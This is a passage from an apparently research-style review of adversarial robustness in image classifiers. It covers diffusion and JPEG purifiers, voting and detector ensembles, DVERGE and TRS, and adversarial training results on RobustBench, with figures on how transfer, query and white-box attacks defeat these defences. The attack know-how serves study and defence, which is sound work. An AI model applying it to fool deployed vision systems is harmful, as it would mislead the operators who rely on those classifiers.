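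The attacker in that test still faced changing noise, so the result was not a lower bound on robust accuracy. Liu and Wei fixed the noise in their own version of the defence by using the same random numbers during the attack and the test. Robust accuracy was 71.9% under ordinary PGD with changing noise, 59.3% when PGD averaged over the noise, and 23.7% with the noise fixed. Another team that fixed the noise measured 16.8%.

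Averaging over noise samples, which had worked against earlier randomised defences, was much less effective here because the noise affects the output so strongly. Changes optimised for two different noise samples had a correlation of only 0.08. Averaging over many samples raised the correlation with the best attack on a given sample to 0.17.

An attacker normally can't know the noise in advance, so the figures near 46% are closer to the white-box risk for a purifier that draws fresh noise each time. An operator who fixed the random numbers to get repeatable answers would have roughly the low protection measured with fixed noise. However, fresh noise lets an attacker resubmit the same image until the purifier fails on one draw.

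Liu and Wei's measurements also contradict the usual account of why purification works. Purification moved attacked images further from the originals, raising the average Euclidean distance from 1.08 to 3.64. With the noise fixed, however, images that started close together came out about four times closer to each other, although around a different point from the original. This squeezing makes a small change to the input less likely to carry the output across a decision boundary. Stronger squeezing went with higher fixed-noise accuracy across several purifiers and settings.

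### One purifier as a surrogate for others

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether keeping the choice of purifier secret protects a system. It used eight target purifiers, including filters, JPEG and diffusion methods. The attacker had access to none of them and made adversarial examples without querying the targets, by running PGD through a fast diffusion purifier with three denoising steps and averaging over its noise. These examples were then sent to the targets. The attacks were untargeted, with a budget of 4/255.

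The table shows five of the eight targets. The middle column gives the success of ordinary PGD, which attacks the classifier and ignores purification.

| Target purifier | Accuracy without attack | Success of ordinary PGD | Success through the surrogate purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 87.0% | 31.4% | 94.2% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 89.4% | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 95.2% | 6.0% | 63.6% |
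| ContrastDiff (diffusion) | 95.4% | 5.0% | 58.0% |
| SSNI (diffusion) | 97.8% | 6.2% | 91.2% |

The average success rate was 80.4%, or 79.5% excluding a target with no purifier. The purifiers themselves may have caused some of the errors, because the classifier misclassified between 2% and 13% of the purified images even without an attack.

The attack's success depended heavily on the choice of surrogate. An attack made through a mean filter succeeded every time against that filter but only 7.4% of the time against DiffPure. Wang and colleagues explain that a weak filter leaves the image sensitive to small changes in many places, most of which a stronger purifier smooths over. On their account, a change that survives a strong purifier has to use places that many other purifiers also leave sensitive.

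The design gave the attacker an important advantage, though, because every target used the same classifier as the surrogate, down to the weights, and only the purifier differed. Wang and colleagues chose this to isolate the purifier's effect. They argue that the shared classifier can't explain the transfer by itself, since attacks built on the mean filter still transferred poorly to diffusion purifiers. That shows a shared classifier isn't enough, but the attack may still need one. When they attacked ordinary classifiers that differed from the surrogate, with the same budget and no purifiers, plain PGD succeeded only 2.8% of the time on average, and the best specialised attack 14.3%. The 80.4% figure therefore applies to a company that puts a secret purifier in front of a publicly available model. A private classifier might be much harder to attack.

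### What a budget of 16/255 can hide

Wang and colleagues also warn that a budget of 16/255, which many transfer studies use for untargeted attacks, can make models fail simply by damaging the picture, even if the models share no particular weakness. The low transfer rates at 4/255 support this warning, as the best specialised attack succeeded 71.9% of the time at 16/255. The larger budget also removes any difference between purifiers. Wang and colleagues' attack had an average success rate of 80.4% at 4/255 and 98.8% at 8/255, and at 16/255 every purifier failed on every image.

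The warning applies less to the tests on commercial models. Jia's attacks also used a budget of 16/255, but they were targeted, and general damage to a photograph would not make a model describe a specific different picture. Wang and colleagues themselves accept targeted attacks at 16/255 as a stricter test. A smaller budget would still have lowered the success rates. Zhao and colleagues found that no attack they tried at 4/255 succeeded more than 20% of the time on GPT-6 models, even without added filters.

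A failure caused by a damaged picture is still a failure for an operator. The warning matters most for claims about why attacks transfer and for comparisons between defences that all fail at the larger budget.

### Realistic reconstructions

Räber and colleagues examined whether some purifiers are harder to break because their output looks more natural. Two learned compressors in their tests have an adjustable realism setting. At the low setting the output is blurred, while at the high setting the compressor generates plausible new detail, such as the texture of leaves. This detail may hide an attacker's changes, and it keeps the image similar to the classifier's training images.

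In a white-box test of one of these compressors, CRDR, with 400 attack steps and a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was 7.7% at low realism and 19.2% at high realism. The high-realism version also had higher clean accuracy (62.0% against 46.1%), but this explains only part of the difference, because it kept 31% of its clean accuracy under attack while the blurred, low-realism version kept 17%. Accuracy fell towards zero in both versions as the budget grew, which is a sign that the attack was working properly and the gain at small budgets was real.

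Liu and Wei's results cast doubt on realism as a general explanation. Across diffusion purifiers, they found no consistent relation between robust accuracy and how closely the purified images as a group resembled ordinary ones. Räber's team varied realism within one compressor, which is a cleaner comparison but covers fewer kinds of purifier. Wang's results are also mixed. Two diffusion purifiers were the hardest targets in the study, but another, SSNI, was easier to attack than JPEG.

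Räber and colleagues also placed the realistic compressor in front of 11 classifiers that were already robust. It lowered the accuracy of all of them.

### The advantage of moving second

Purification works very well when the attacker has not planned for it. Li and colleagues tested DiffPure on photographs of house numbers, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, against attackers who did not know about the purifier. Three query attacks reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy to between 9% and 17%. With DiffPure, accuracy stayed at about 92% under each attack, and was 91.5% against examples transferred from the undefended classifier. The best adversarially trained classifier in the comparison averaged 81.4%. This is a substantial benefit for an operator whose attackers are mostly unsophisticated.

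The benefit of sanitisation depends on who moves first. Some artists protect their work from imitation by adding small adversarial changes to the images they publish, so that a generative model trained on the images fails to learn their style. This reverses the usual roles, since the artist makes the adversarial change and the imitator does the sanitising. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) cleaned protected images with purification and with simple tools such as image upscaling before training on them. Their study with human judges found that imitators could get around every protection they tested.

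An artist can't change an image once others have downloaded it, but an imitator can try several purifiers and keep the one that works best. Usually, though, the operator installs the purifier first and the attacker adapts to it. The experiments with JPEG and diffusion purifiers show how much this puts the operator at a disadvantage. The operator could change purifiers often to regain the advantage, but Wang's results suggest that this helps little if the purifiers share weaknesses and the classifier stays the same.

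### Removing changes and keeping content

A stronger filter removes more of an attacker's change but also more of the picture. In Liu and Wei's fixed-noise tests, robust accuracy was 0.1% with ten steps of added noise, 23.7% with 100 steps and 35.3% with 150. Li and colleagues found that clean accuracy fell steadily as they added noise. DiffPure needs enough noise to make an altered image nearly indistinguishable from its original, and that much noise also damages the shapes the classifier relies on. Räber and colleagues describe the same problem for compression, where too little leaves the attack in place and too much makes the object unrecognisable.

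At least on CIFAR-10, the conflict between removing an attacker's changes and keeping useful detail is avoidable in principle. Yang and colleagues measured gaps between classes wide enough that a filter could merge every photograph with all its altered copies at 8/255 without merging two classes. Practical filters can't do this because they follow general rules about which details matter, and the same fine detail might be an attacker's change or the only difference between two similar birds or two printed digits.

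Li and colleagues trained the purifier on adversarial examples so that it learns what attacks on the classifier look like. Against a white-box attacker on CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy from 42.2% for DiffPure to 47.7%, so the classifier still misclassified more than half of the attacked images. Clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 92.5% to 91.9%.

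## Experiments on ensembles

A system that relies on a single classifier or purifier fails whenever an attacker beats that component. To avoid this dependence, some ensembles have several models vote on each input, while others combine several defences or detectors and flag an input if any one of them does. Ensemble adversarial training, despite its name, produces a single model, which is trained on adversarial examples made on other models. Voting and combined detectors work best when the components make different mistakes. Ensemble adversarial training needs models to make similar mistakes, because examples made on a few models are useful only if they resemble the ones an attacker will make on another.

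### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose an attack fools each of three models with probability p, independently of the others, and fooled models agree on the wrong answer. The majority is wrong if two or three models are fooled, which has probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³

Suppose an adversarial example fools each of three models independently with probability p. If p is 0.4, it fools a majority vote with probability 0.35, so voting helps a little. If p is 0.7, that probability is 0.78, so voting is worse than using a single model. Adding more models strengthens both effects, and with 11 models the probabilities are 0.25 and 0.92.

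If the models always err together, voting changes nothing. Suppose instead that half of all attacks exploit a weakness common to every model, and so fool either all the models or none, while the models err independently on the other half. With p at 0.4, three models reduce the attack success rate only to 0.38, and 11 models to 0.32. Adding more models can't bring it below 0.20, because voting can't stop attacks that fool every model. The transfer experiments showed that models trained on similar data share many weaknesses.

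A system can also accept an input only when all its models agree, and flag the rest. If the models' errors are independent, an attack that fools each of three models with probability 0.4 then succeeds only 6.4% of the time. Buffer Zones, the most resistant of the defences that Mahmood and colleagues tested, uses this rule, which lowers its accuracy on clean inputs.

These formulas assume that the attacker ignores the ensemble when making the example. An attacker who can inspect the members, or good surrogates for them, can look for one change that fools them all. Suppose eight nearly linear models have gradients of length 1, all at right angles to one another. If the attacker adds up the eight gradients and scales the sum to fit the budget, the change has 1/√8, or 35%, of the effect on each model that the same budget could have on one model alone. Fooling all eight therefore takes a change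 about 2.8 times as large as fooling one. The independence formula would put the attacker's chance of success at about 1 in 1,500, which greatly overstates the protection.

Some systems pick a model at random for each input instead of taking a majority vote. If an adversarial example fools one model out of three, a vote blocks it every time, but random switching lets it through a third of the time. An attacker who can submit it five times has an 87% chance of at least one success. Switching does better than voting against an example that fools two of the three, but this advantage shrinks with each further attempt.

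### Combined filters and detectors

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested combined defences against an attacker who knew everything about them. One of the defences, feature squeezing, runs the classifier on the original image, on a copy with fewer colour levels and on a copy smoothed by a median filter. It flags the image if the outputs differ too much. Its designers expected the two filters to complement each other, and had reported 99.74% detection accuracy on a mix of ordinary images and simple attacks.

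He et al. ran the classifier on the original and smoothed images together and followed the gradients from both. Rounding blocks gradients, so they took no gradient from the rounded copy and only checked it during the search. They found an undetected adversarial example for every image.

He et al. also attacked an ensemble of one general classifier and 20 specialists, each trained on a subset of the ten digits. The ensemble's designers expected that no attack could fool the general classifier and all the relevant specialists at once. The attack added up the losses of these classifiers and got all of them to agree on a randomly chosen wrong digit, again for every image.

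The third ensemble combined three detectors that different teams had designed separately. The table gives the average Euclidean length of the changes the attack needed, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Defence | Images | Change needed without it | Change needed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding alone | Digits | 1.38 | 3.86 |
| Feature squeezing | Digits | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Rounding alone | CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
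| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| General classifier and specialists | Digits | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

Every combination made the attacker change the image more, but the changes stayed small. A change of 0.18, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, shifts each value by less than one of its 255 brightness steps. Feature squeezing appeared weaker than rounding alone on CIFAR-10, probably because the search against rounding alone missed smaller changes. That search had no gradients through the rounding and relied partly on luck.

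The three detectors added so little to one another because they shared weaknesses. When He and colleagues made examples to evade only the detector trained on images, 96% of them also evaded a detector based on the network's last hidden layer. Examples made for the hidden-layer detector evaded the image detector 21% of the time. An attacker can therefore concentrate on the detector that is harder to evade and often get past the easier one without extra work.

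Meng, Su and colleagues replied in *Ensembles of Many Diverse Weak Defenses can be Strong* that ensembles of weak defences can work if they contain enough different members, each using its own transformation of the input. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) designed adaptive attacks for ensembles based on input transformations and found these ensembles less robust than expected. *CARE* (2024) reviewed the wider literature, including attacks that evaded decision-tree ensembles using only their final decisions, and concluded that the value of ensembles for robustness remained unclear.

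### Three ensembles in the 2020 retest

Three of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 were ensembles. The first, Ensemble Diversity, trains its networks to differ in their predictions for the less likely classes while still agreeing on the correct one. The second has several networks jointly predict a code word, then picks the class whose code word is closest. The third, EMPIR, takes a vote among one ordinary network and two that store their numbers with very low precision.

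| Defence, on CIFAR-10 | Reported robust accuracy | Robust accuracy after the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble Diversity | 48.4% at a budget of 0.01 | 0% at 0.01 |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% at 0.031 | Under 5% at 0.031 |
| EMPIR | 13.5% at 0.1 | 1.5% at 0.031 |

These budgets are on the 0-to-1 scale, so 0.031 is about 8/255 and 0.01 is about 2.5/255.

Ensemble Diversity didn't seem to mask its gradients, so Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the original attacks had stopped too early. The original evaluation had run PGD and two similar attacks for only ten steps each. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 steps and to 10% with 250, and more steps made no further difference. Three attempts per image reduced it to 7%.

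PGD had now stalled, so the researchers switched to an attack that starts from a heavily altered image the ensemble already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. This reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating the attack a few times on the remaining images reduced accuracy to zero. One warning sign in the original paper was that, at a perturbation budget of 0.02, it reported higher accuracy for the ensemble (30.4%) than for a leading adversarially trained model (27.8%).

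Breaking EMPIR took even less work. The attack averaged the three networks' probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD on the average, even though EMPIR itself combines their predictions by vote. The low-precision networks evidently shared enough weaknesses with the ordinary one for this rough approximation to work.

### Ensemble adversarial training

Adversarial training on a large dataset took a lot of computation in 2017, so developers often used one-step attacks to make the training examples. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that a network trained this way can learn to weaken these attacks without becoming robust. Its loss curves sharply near each image, so a single gradient step goes in a poor direction. The image changes made by one-step and many-step attacks had an average cosine similarity of 0.13 in an ordinary Inception v3 network, but 0.02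 in a network trained on one-step examples. Changes computed on an undefended network were not misdirected by this curvature and often still fooled the trained network.

To fix this, they also trained the network on adversarial examples made on other networks, whose weights stayed fixed. The network in training could not weaken those examples, so it had to learn to classify them. They also proved that a network robust to such examples has a bounded error rate against future black-box attacks, as long as these attacks are not "much stronger" on average than the ones used in training.

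The method did very well at first. Their best network won the first round of a 2017 competition at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, where rival teams attacked it without access to its internals. The researchers then released the network, and most of the top entries in the final round built on it.

The proviso in the theorem soon mattered, because transfer attacks got much stronger. In April 2020 the developers added a note to the paper, reporting that the best attack by then reduced their most robust network's accuracy to 22% at a budget of 16/255. They said their method still helped, but that adversarial training with many-step attacks now worked better.

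A recent attack leaves little of the original advantage of ensemble adversarial training. In *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) used one ordinary Inception-v3 network as the surrogate. At each of ten steps, the attack averaged gradients over 21 stretched and tilted views of the image. With a budget of 16/255, the untargeted attacks succeeded 96.2%, 93.3% and 89.7% of the time against three networks trained with ensemble adversarial training.

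The same attack succeeded 96.4% of the time against Inception-v4, an undefended relative of the surrogate. Two of the three defended networks shared the surrogate's design, which helped the attacker. The budget is large enough for general damage to the picture to cause some of the errors, as Wang and colleagues warned, but that doesn't explain why the attack fooled a network with ordinary adversarial training only 43.0% of the time. That network may also have differed in design.

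### Training the members to have different weaknesses

The strongest evidence for diversity comes from ensembles whose members learn to avoid one another's weaknesses. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) starts with ordinary networks and takes two training images, such as a car and a cat. It alters the car slightly, so that a person still sees a car but an inner layer of one network responds as it does to the cat. The other networks then train on this image with the label "car", so they learn to ignore the hidden pattern that makes the first network respond as it would to a cat. Each network is used in turn to generate altered images for the others.

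Unlike adversarial training, this training method lets a network keep fragile features as long as the other networks rely on different ones, which preserves more accuracy on clean inputs. In an ensemble of three networks trained this way, only 3% to 6% of the adversarial examples that fooled one member also fooled another. For Ensemble Diversity, the figure was 60% to 70%.

The table shows results for ensembles of eight small networks on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 0.03 (about 8/255). In the transfer tests, the attacker made 30 adversarial versions of each image, and the ensemble had to classify all 30 correctly.

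| Training | Clean accuracy | Transfer from ordinary surrogates | Transfer from surrogates trained the same way | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 0% | Not reported | 0% |
| Ensemble Diversity | 93.4% | 0% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| DVERGE | 91.1% | 65.0% | 32.0% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 74.9% | Not reported | 48.9% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 85.0% | 76.8% | Not reported | 40.8% |

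DVERGE raises an ensemble's accuracy under a transfer attack from 0% to 65% and lowers its clean accuracy by only about three points. The attacker in this test has ordinary surrogates and can't see the ensemble's weights. An attacker who knows the training method can train surrogates the same way, which halves the ensemble's accuracy. One who also has the weights can fool the ensemble on nearly nine images in ten.

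Which method performs better also depends on the perturbation budget. At 0.01, DVERGE resisted transfer attacks on 85.2% of images, against 78.2% for adversarial training. At 0.07, the figures were 11.2% and 63.9%. Yang and colleagues explain that DVERGE spreads weaknesses among the members without removing them, so a larger perturbation can still exploit several at once. Combining the two methods gave the best transfer result at 0.03 and recovered some clean accuracy, but lowered white-box robustness.

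Diversity was also hard to maintain in larger ensembles, and two members can fail together even when average transfer is low. When DVERGE used a larger budget in training, transfer between most members fell, but in one ensemble of five, 79% of the adversarial examples made on the second network also fooled the fourth.

*TRS* (2021) investigates why differing gradients may not be enough. Two jagged decision boundaries can run close together while their gradients point in different directions at almost every point, so a slightly larger change crosses both. For small targeted attacks, the paper proves that the chance of fooling two models together is at most

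(ξ₁ + ξ₂) / (ℓ − εB · (1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²)

Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the models' average losses on ordinary images, and ℓ is the smallest loss that either model gives for the attacker's chosen answer on an unaltered image. S is the highest cosine similarity between the two models' gradients, B limits the gradients' length, and β limits how quickly they change. Reducing S from 1 (same direction) to 0 (perpendicular) shrinks the middle term only from 2εB to about 1.71εB, while halving B halves it. Making the models smoother therefore improves the bound more than making their gradients point in different directions.

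TRS therefore penalises both similar gradients and steep ones, including the steepest found near each training image. An ensemble trained only to have dissimilar gradients kept 56.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a one-step attack with a budget of 0.02, but 0% under 50 steps of PGD, even with half that budget. The full TRS method kept 50.5% under PGD with a budget of 0.01 and 15.1% at 0.02, compared with 37.1% and 10.5% for DVERGE.

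TRS also did better under transfer attacks with large budgets. At a budget of 0.06, it kept over 25% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while every other ensemble in the comparison had less than 6%. The comparison did not include adversarially trained ensembles, which kept about 66% at the same budget in a similar test in the DVERGE paper. The main transfer test for TRS also used only ordinary ensembles as surrogates. DVERGE lost half its accuracy when the surrogates were trained the same way as the target, so the TRS figure may be too high for an attacker who knows how TRS was trained.

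### One network as its own ensemble

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) looks for diversity inside a single network. The defence makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds random noise before and after enlarging each copy to full size, and gives the stack to the network. Low-resolution copies lose fine patterns. For example, if shrinking the image averages each block of four pixels, an attacker's change of +8, −8, −8 and +8 to a block cancels out, but a change of +8 to all four pixels survives.

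The defence also combines predictions from several layers inside the network, not just the last one. A simple average would let one layer with an extreme score dominate, so the designers proposed a more robust rule. They hoped that an attack on the final answer would leave some earlier layers unaffected.

Within months, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reported that gradient masking had distorted the original tests. The design makes this likely because it adds fresh noise on every run, and its rule for ignoring extreme scores also hides their gradients. The layers' predictions are also not independent. Later layers build on the output of earlier ones, so a change that corrupts an early layer can disrupt the predictions of all the layers after it.

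### What would show lasting protection

Low transfer between members is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how hard it is to fool them together. A better test would be to search directly for the smallest change that defeats the whole system, using long attacks with several starting points and different search methods. Ensemble Diversity's fall from 48.4% to 0% shows how much a stronger test can change the result.

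The black-box test should give the attacker an increasing number of surrogates trained with the same defence. In earlier experiments, each doubling of the surrogates raised the attack success rate by a roughly constant number of percentage points. If an ensemble's weaknesses differed from those of other models, the success rate should level off well below 100%, and should still do so when another team designs the attack.

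Testers should also compare the ensemble with a single larger network that has had adversarial training and uses the same total computation, since eight networks take about eight times as much computation to run as one. Only a gain over that network, at several budgets and with similar clean accuracy, would show that diversity had helped. Testers would also need to repeat the comparison as attacks improve, because ensemble adversarial training looked like the best black-box defence available in 2017 but stopped almost nothing in some tests nine years later.

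## Experiments on adversarial training

In the ensemble comparisons, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy the most but kept the most robustness against attackers who had the weights. It also stops most black-box attacks made on ordinary surrogates. It is much less effective when the attacker's surrogate was also adversarially trained, or when the perturbations are larger than those used in training.

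### One training step

Mądry's objective is to minimise the worst loss that any allowed change can cause. Nobody can compute that worst loss exactly for a large network, so training estimates it by running a few steps of PGD on each image in a batch to find a change that raises the loss. It then keeps those changes fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, using the correct labels. The adjusted network makes different mistakes, so the next batch needs a fresh attack.

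A small example shows how adversarial training changes a classifier's weights. Suppose a linear classifier adds two input values, each with a weight of 1, and a positive score means "cat". A picture of a cat has the values 1 and 0.1, so its score is 1.1. An attacker who can change each value by up to 0.2 lowers them to 0.8 and −0.1, and the score falls to 0.7. In logistic regression, each update changes a weight in proportion to the value it multiplies. With a step size of 1, training on the original picture moves the weights to 1.25 and 1.02, while training on the altered one moves them to 1.27 and 0.97. Ordinary training therefore increases the second weight, while adversarial training reduces it because the attacker can reverse the second value's sign. The second value behaves like the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described.

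With the usual ten attack steps, each iteration of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary training iteration, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. A variant called free adversarial training needs less compute because it uses each gradient calculation to update both the image and the weights, repeating this several times on the same batch.

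### Why it has survived retesting

Most of the broken defences added something, such as rounding or random noise, that attackers learned to work around. Adversarial training adds nothing like this to the finished network and leaves its gradients usable, so an attacker with the weights has to repeat roughly the search for adversarial examples that training already included. The defence works only if the training attack is strong, as the failures of one-step training showed.

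The public leaderboard RobustBench tests networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four white-box and black-box attacks, and also records any lower result from an adaptive attack. In 2017 Mądry's network had a robust accuracy of 45.8% on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD. RobustBench now lists a version of it at 44.04%, so years of better attacks have lowered the figure by less than two percentage points. Several later defences on the leaderboard have clean accuracies of about 90% but robust accuracies between 0% and 1.4%.

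An attacker with the weights of Mądry's network can fool it on more than half of the images. The later defences lost almost all their protection once a suitable attack existed. An operator can plan around a residual error that stays roughly constant, for instance by adding other checks, but not around a defence that fails almost completely.

However, the leaderboard generally accepts only defences that have usable gradients, make no random choices and run no optimisation when they classify an image, according to its documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* page. These rules exclude many defences that merely make gradient attacks harder, as well as diffusion purifiers that draw fresh noise.

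### The best results so far

In April 2026 the top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench was one that Bartoldson's team had trained in 2024. It had a robust accuracy of 73.71% at a budget of 8/255, and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. Progress has slowed, as the best entries had robust accuracies of 59.53% in 2019, 65.87% in 2020 and 71.07% in 2023.

The runner-up, MeanSparse, shows why a fixed set of attacks isn't enough. It modifies the inner layers of the top network to suppress small variations, and it scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have been a record. An adaptive attack reduced that to 73.10%, slightly below the score of the network it was meant to improve. No entry dates from after 2024, and as of August 2025 the project's code had last changed in March 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms. The record may have lasted partly because people stopped submitting, so better networks may exist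 elsewhere.

ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 categories, is harder. The usual budget there is 4/255, half that for CIFAR-10. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) reproduces a ranking in which the best network, Swin-L, had a robust accuracy of 59.56%. Swin-L is a large vision transformer with 197 million parameters.

### Black-box attacks made on ordinary surrogates

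All these figures are for attackers who have the network's weights. Djilani's team tested the same networks against black-box attacks, because designers of such attacks mostly test them on undefended or weakly defended models. The team used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and a perturbation budget of 4/255 to run nine transfer attacks and four attacks that query the target. The attacks were untargeted, so an attack succeeded if it changed the network's answer. The surrogates had only ordinary training.

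The table compares two networks of the same design, ResNet-50, one undefended and one adversarially trained, with the Swin-L.

| Attack | Undefended ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGV (transfer) | 90.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| BASES (surrogates and queries) | 81.1% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| TREMBA (surrogates and queries) | 89.6% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Square (queries only) | 79.0% | 16.1% | 8.7% |
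| AutoAttack (includes white-box) | Not reported | 43.8% | 26.0% |

LGV attacks many slightly different versions of one surrogate. BASES reweights its ten surrogates according to the target's responses, and TREMBA uses surrogates to find the kinds of change most likely to work. All three nearly always failed against a basic form of adversarial training from 2020. With four times as many queries, BASES and TREMBA still succeeded far less often than against the undefended network. Even at a perturbation limit of 16/255, only TREMBA and two purely query-based attacks succeeded more than 20% of the time.

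Square, which needs no surrogate, was the best black-box attack, with a success rate of 8.7% against the Swin-L. That is low for a single photograph, but an attacker with eight suitable photographs, each with that chance, would have slightly better than even odds that at least one worked.

Networks that did better under AutoAttack usually also did better against the black-box attacks, with two exceptions. First, among the strongest networks, doubling the size made AutoAttack slightly less successful but hardly affected the black-box attacks. The second exception was a defence that combined an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one to improve clean accuracy. It ranked second under AutoAttack, with 58.50%, but several transfer attacks worked better on it than on networks with basic adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suggest that the ordinary network makes the defence vulnerable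 to attacks made on ordinary surrogates.

### Attacks made on robust surrogates

Developers publish many adversarially trained networks, which attackers can use as surrogates. When Djilani and colleagues used them this way, success rates against robust targets rose by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Against the Swin-L, the success rate of BASES rose from 1.3% to 12.6%, helped by a smaller network from the team that had trained the target. That of GHOST, a simpler attack, rose from 0.5% to 8.2%. The gradients of robust networks aligned better with one another than with those of ordinary networks, even across quite different designs, as the alignment account of transfer predicts.

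Awad and colleagues found a much larger effect. They used free adversarial training on 36 network designs on ImageNet and compared the results with ordinary versions of the same designs. Four of the small designs served as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in both versions. The attack, momentum integrated gradients (MIG), averages gradients over copies of the image that range from nearly black to full brightness. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 photographs.

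| Surrogates | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 64.3% | 78.3% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |

Adversarially trained targets lost about 16 points against attacks from ordinary surrogates, while ordinary targets lost about 45. But adversarially trained targets did worse than ordinary ones when the surrogates were also adversarially trained. The pattern held across convolutional networks and vision transformers, although attacks usually transferred less well between the two families.

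The 13.16% figure depends heavily on the budget. The networks learned from changes of at most 2/255, but the transfer test allowed 16/255, eight times as much. In the white-box tests by Awad and colleagues, one typical network scored 63.5% on ordinary photographs, 33.3% at 2/255 and 8.1% at 5/255, so it had little protection left at less than a third of the transfer test's budget. The transfer result doesn't establish that a network trained for changes of 16/255 would fail in the same way. Wang and colleagues also warned that changes of that size can damage the picture itself.

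The comparison between surrogates is stronger evidence. Both kinds used the same budget on the same photographs, so damage alone would not easily explain a 35-point difference in the targets' accuracy. RobustBlack also found that robust surrogates are better against robust targets, at 4/255. The direction of the effect is therefore well supported, but at realistic budgets and with better-trained targets the effect was only a few points in most cases.

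The two experiments gave different results against ordinary targets. Awad's adversarially trained surrogates were slightly better than ordinary ones, while RobustBlack's were worse by an average of 35 percentage points. For example, the success rate of BASES against the undefended ResNet-50 fell from 81.1% to 17.9%. The likely reason is that Awad's surrogates were only mildly robust and its attacks had a large budget. An attack on a very robust surrogate has to alter large, visible features, and a budget of 4/255 leaves little room for that. An attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained may therefore have to try both kinds of surrogate.

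Awad and colleagues attribute the effect to the image features the networks use. On a photograph of an ostrich, the adversarially trained network relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied on feather texture and patches of background. If robust networks all depend on the same visible parts, a change that disrupts those parts should fool many of them. This explanation fits earlier findings on fragile and visible features, but a few example pictures are weak evidence for it. They also warn, more convincingly, that publishing a robust network gives attackers a better surrogate for attacking other robust networks.

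### Training against public models

An operator who can keep the weights secret may not need protection from every possible attack. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) uses a form of adversarial training designed to defend against an attacker who only downloads public models and runs known transfer attacks on them. This attacker can't train a surrogate or send many queries.

The method makes its training examples using a few public models instead of the network being trained. For CIFAR-10, the team chose four models that had been trained in different ways: one with ordinary training, two with different kinds of adversarial training, and one for resistance to blur, noise and similar faults. The team then tested the network against 264 combinations of 24 public models and 11 attack methods. The table shows accuracy under the most successful combination, and its middle row shows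 the best adversarially trained network of the same design.

| Network | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.3% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained | 85.3% | 68.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef loses almost no clean accuracy and beats standard adversarial training by 20 points or more under attack. It also works against attacks that were not used in training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 90.3% against the combinations used in training and 88.6% against the most damaging of the others, while on ImageNet the drop was larger, from 70.6% to 63.0%. Training on all 24 models instead of four raised accuracy under attack by only about one point and lowered clean accuracy by about the same amount, so public transfer attacks evidently have a lot in common.

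The ImageNet comparison may be unfair to the adversarially trained network. The surrogates include an adversarially trained ResNet-50 by Salman and colleagues, which appears to be the network in the middle row. If the test used it against itself, that attack was in effect white-box. That would fit the network's score of 36.2%, which is close to its 35.0% under AutoAttack. The CIFAR-10 comparison doesn't have this problem, because its surrogates don't include the network in the middle row.

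PubDef fails outside its intended setting. On CIFAR-10, a PGD attack with access to the weights reduces its accuracy to 0%. After 1,000 queries by the Square attack, its accuracy is 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for the adversarially trained network. Adding random noise to each input raises these two figures to 79.8% and 78.9%, so an operator could close this gap by adding noise as a second defence, though the noise lowers PubDef's clean accuracy by about seven points.

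Sitawarin and colleagues also accept that a well-funded attacker could train a private surrogate and might then get past PubDef. Surrogates trained like the target badly weakened DVERGE, and PubDef might do no better. PubDef suits an operator who keeps the weights secret, limits queries and faces attackers who use standard tools.

### Changes of another size or kind

Adversarial training protects best against the changes used in training, and the protection weakens as the changes get larger. Awad's largest vision transformer scored 72.4% on ordinary photographs, 36.6% under PGD at the training budget of 2/255, and 6.7% at 5/255. Accuracy declines gradually between those two budgets, but a developer has to choose the training budget without knowing which one an attacker will use.

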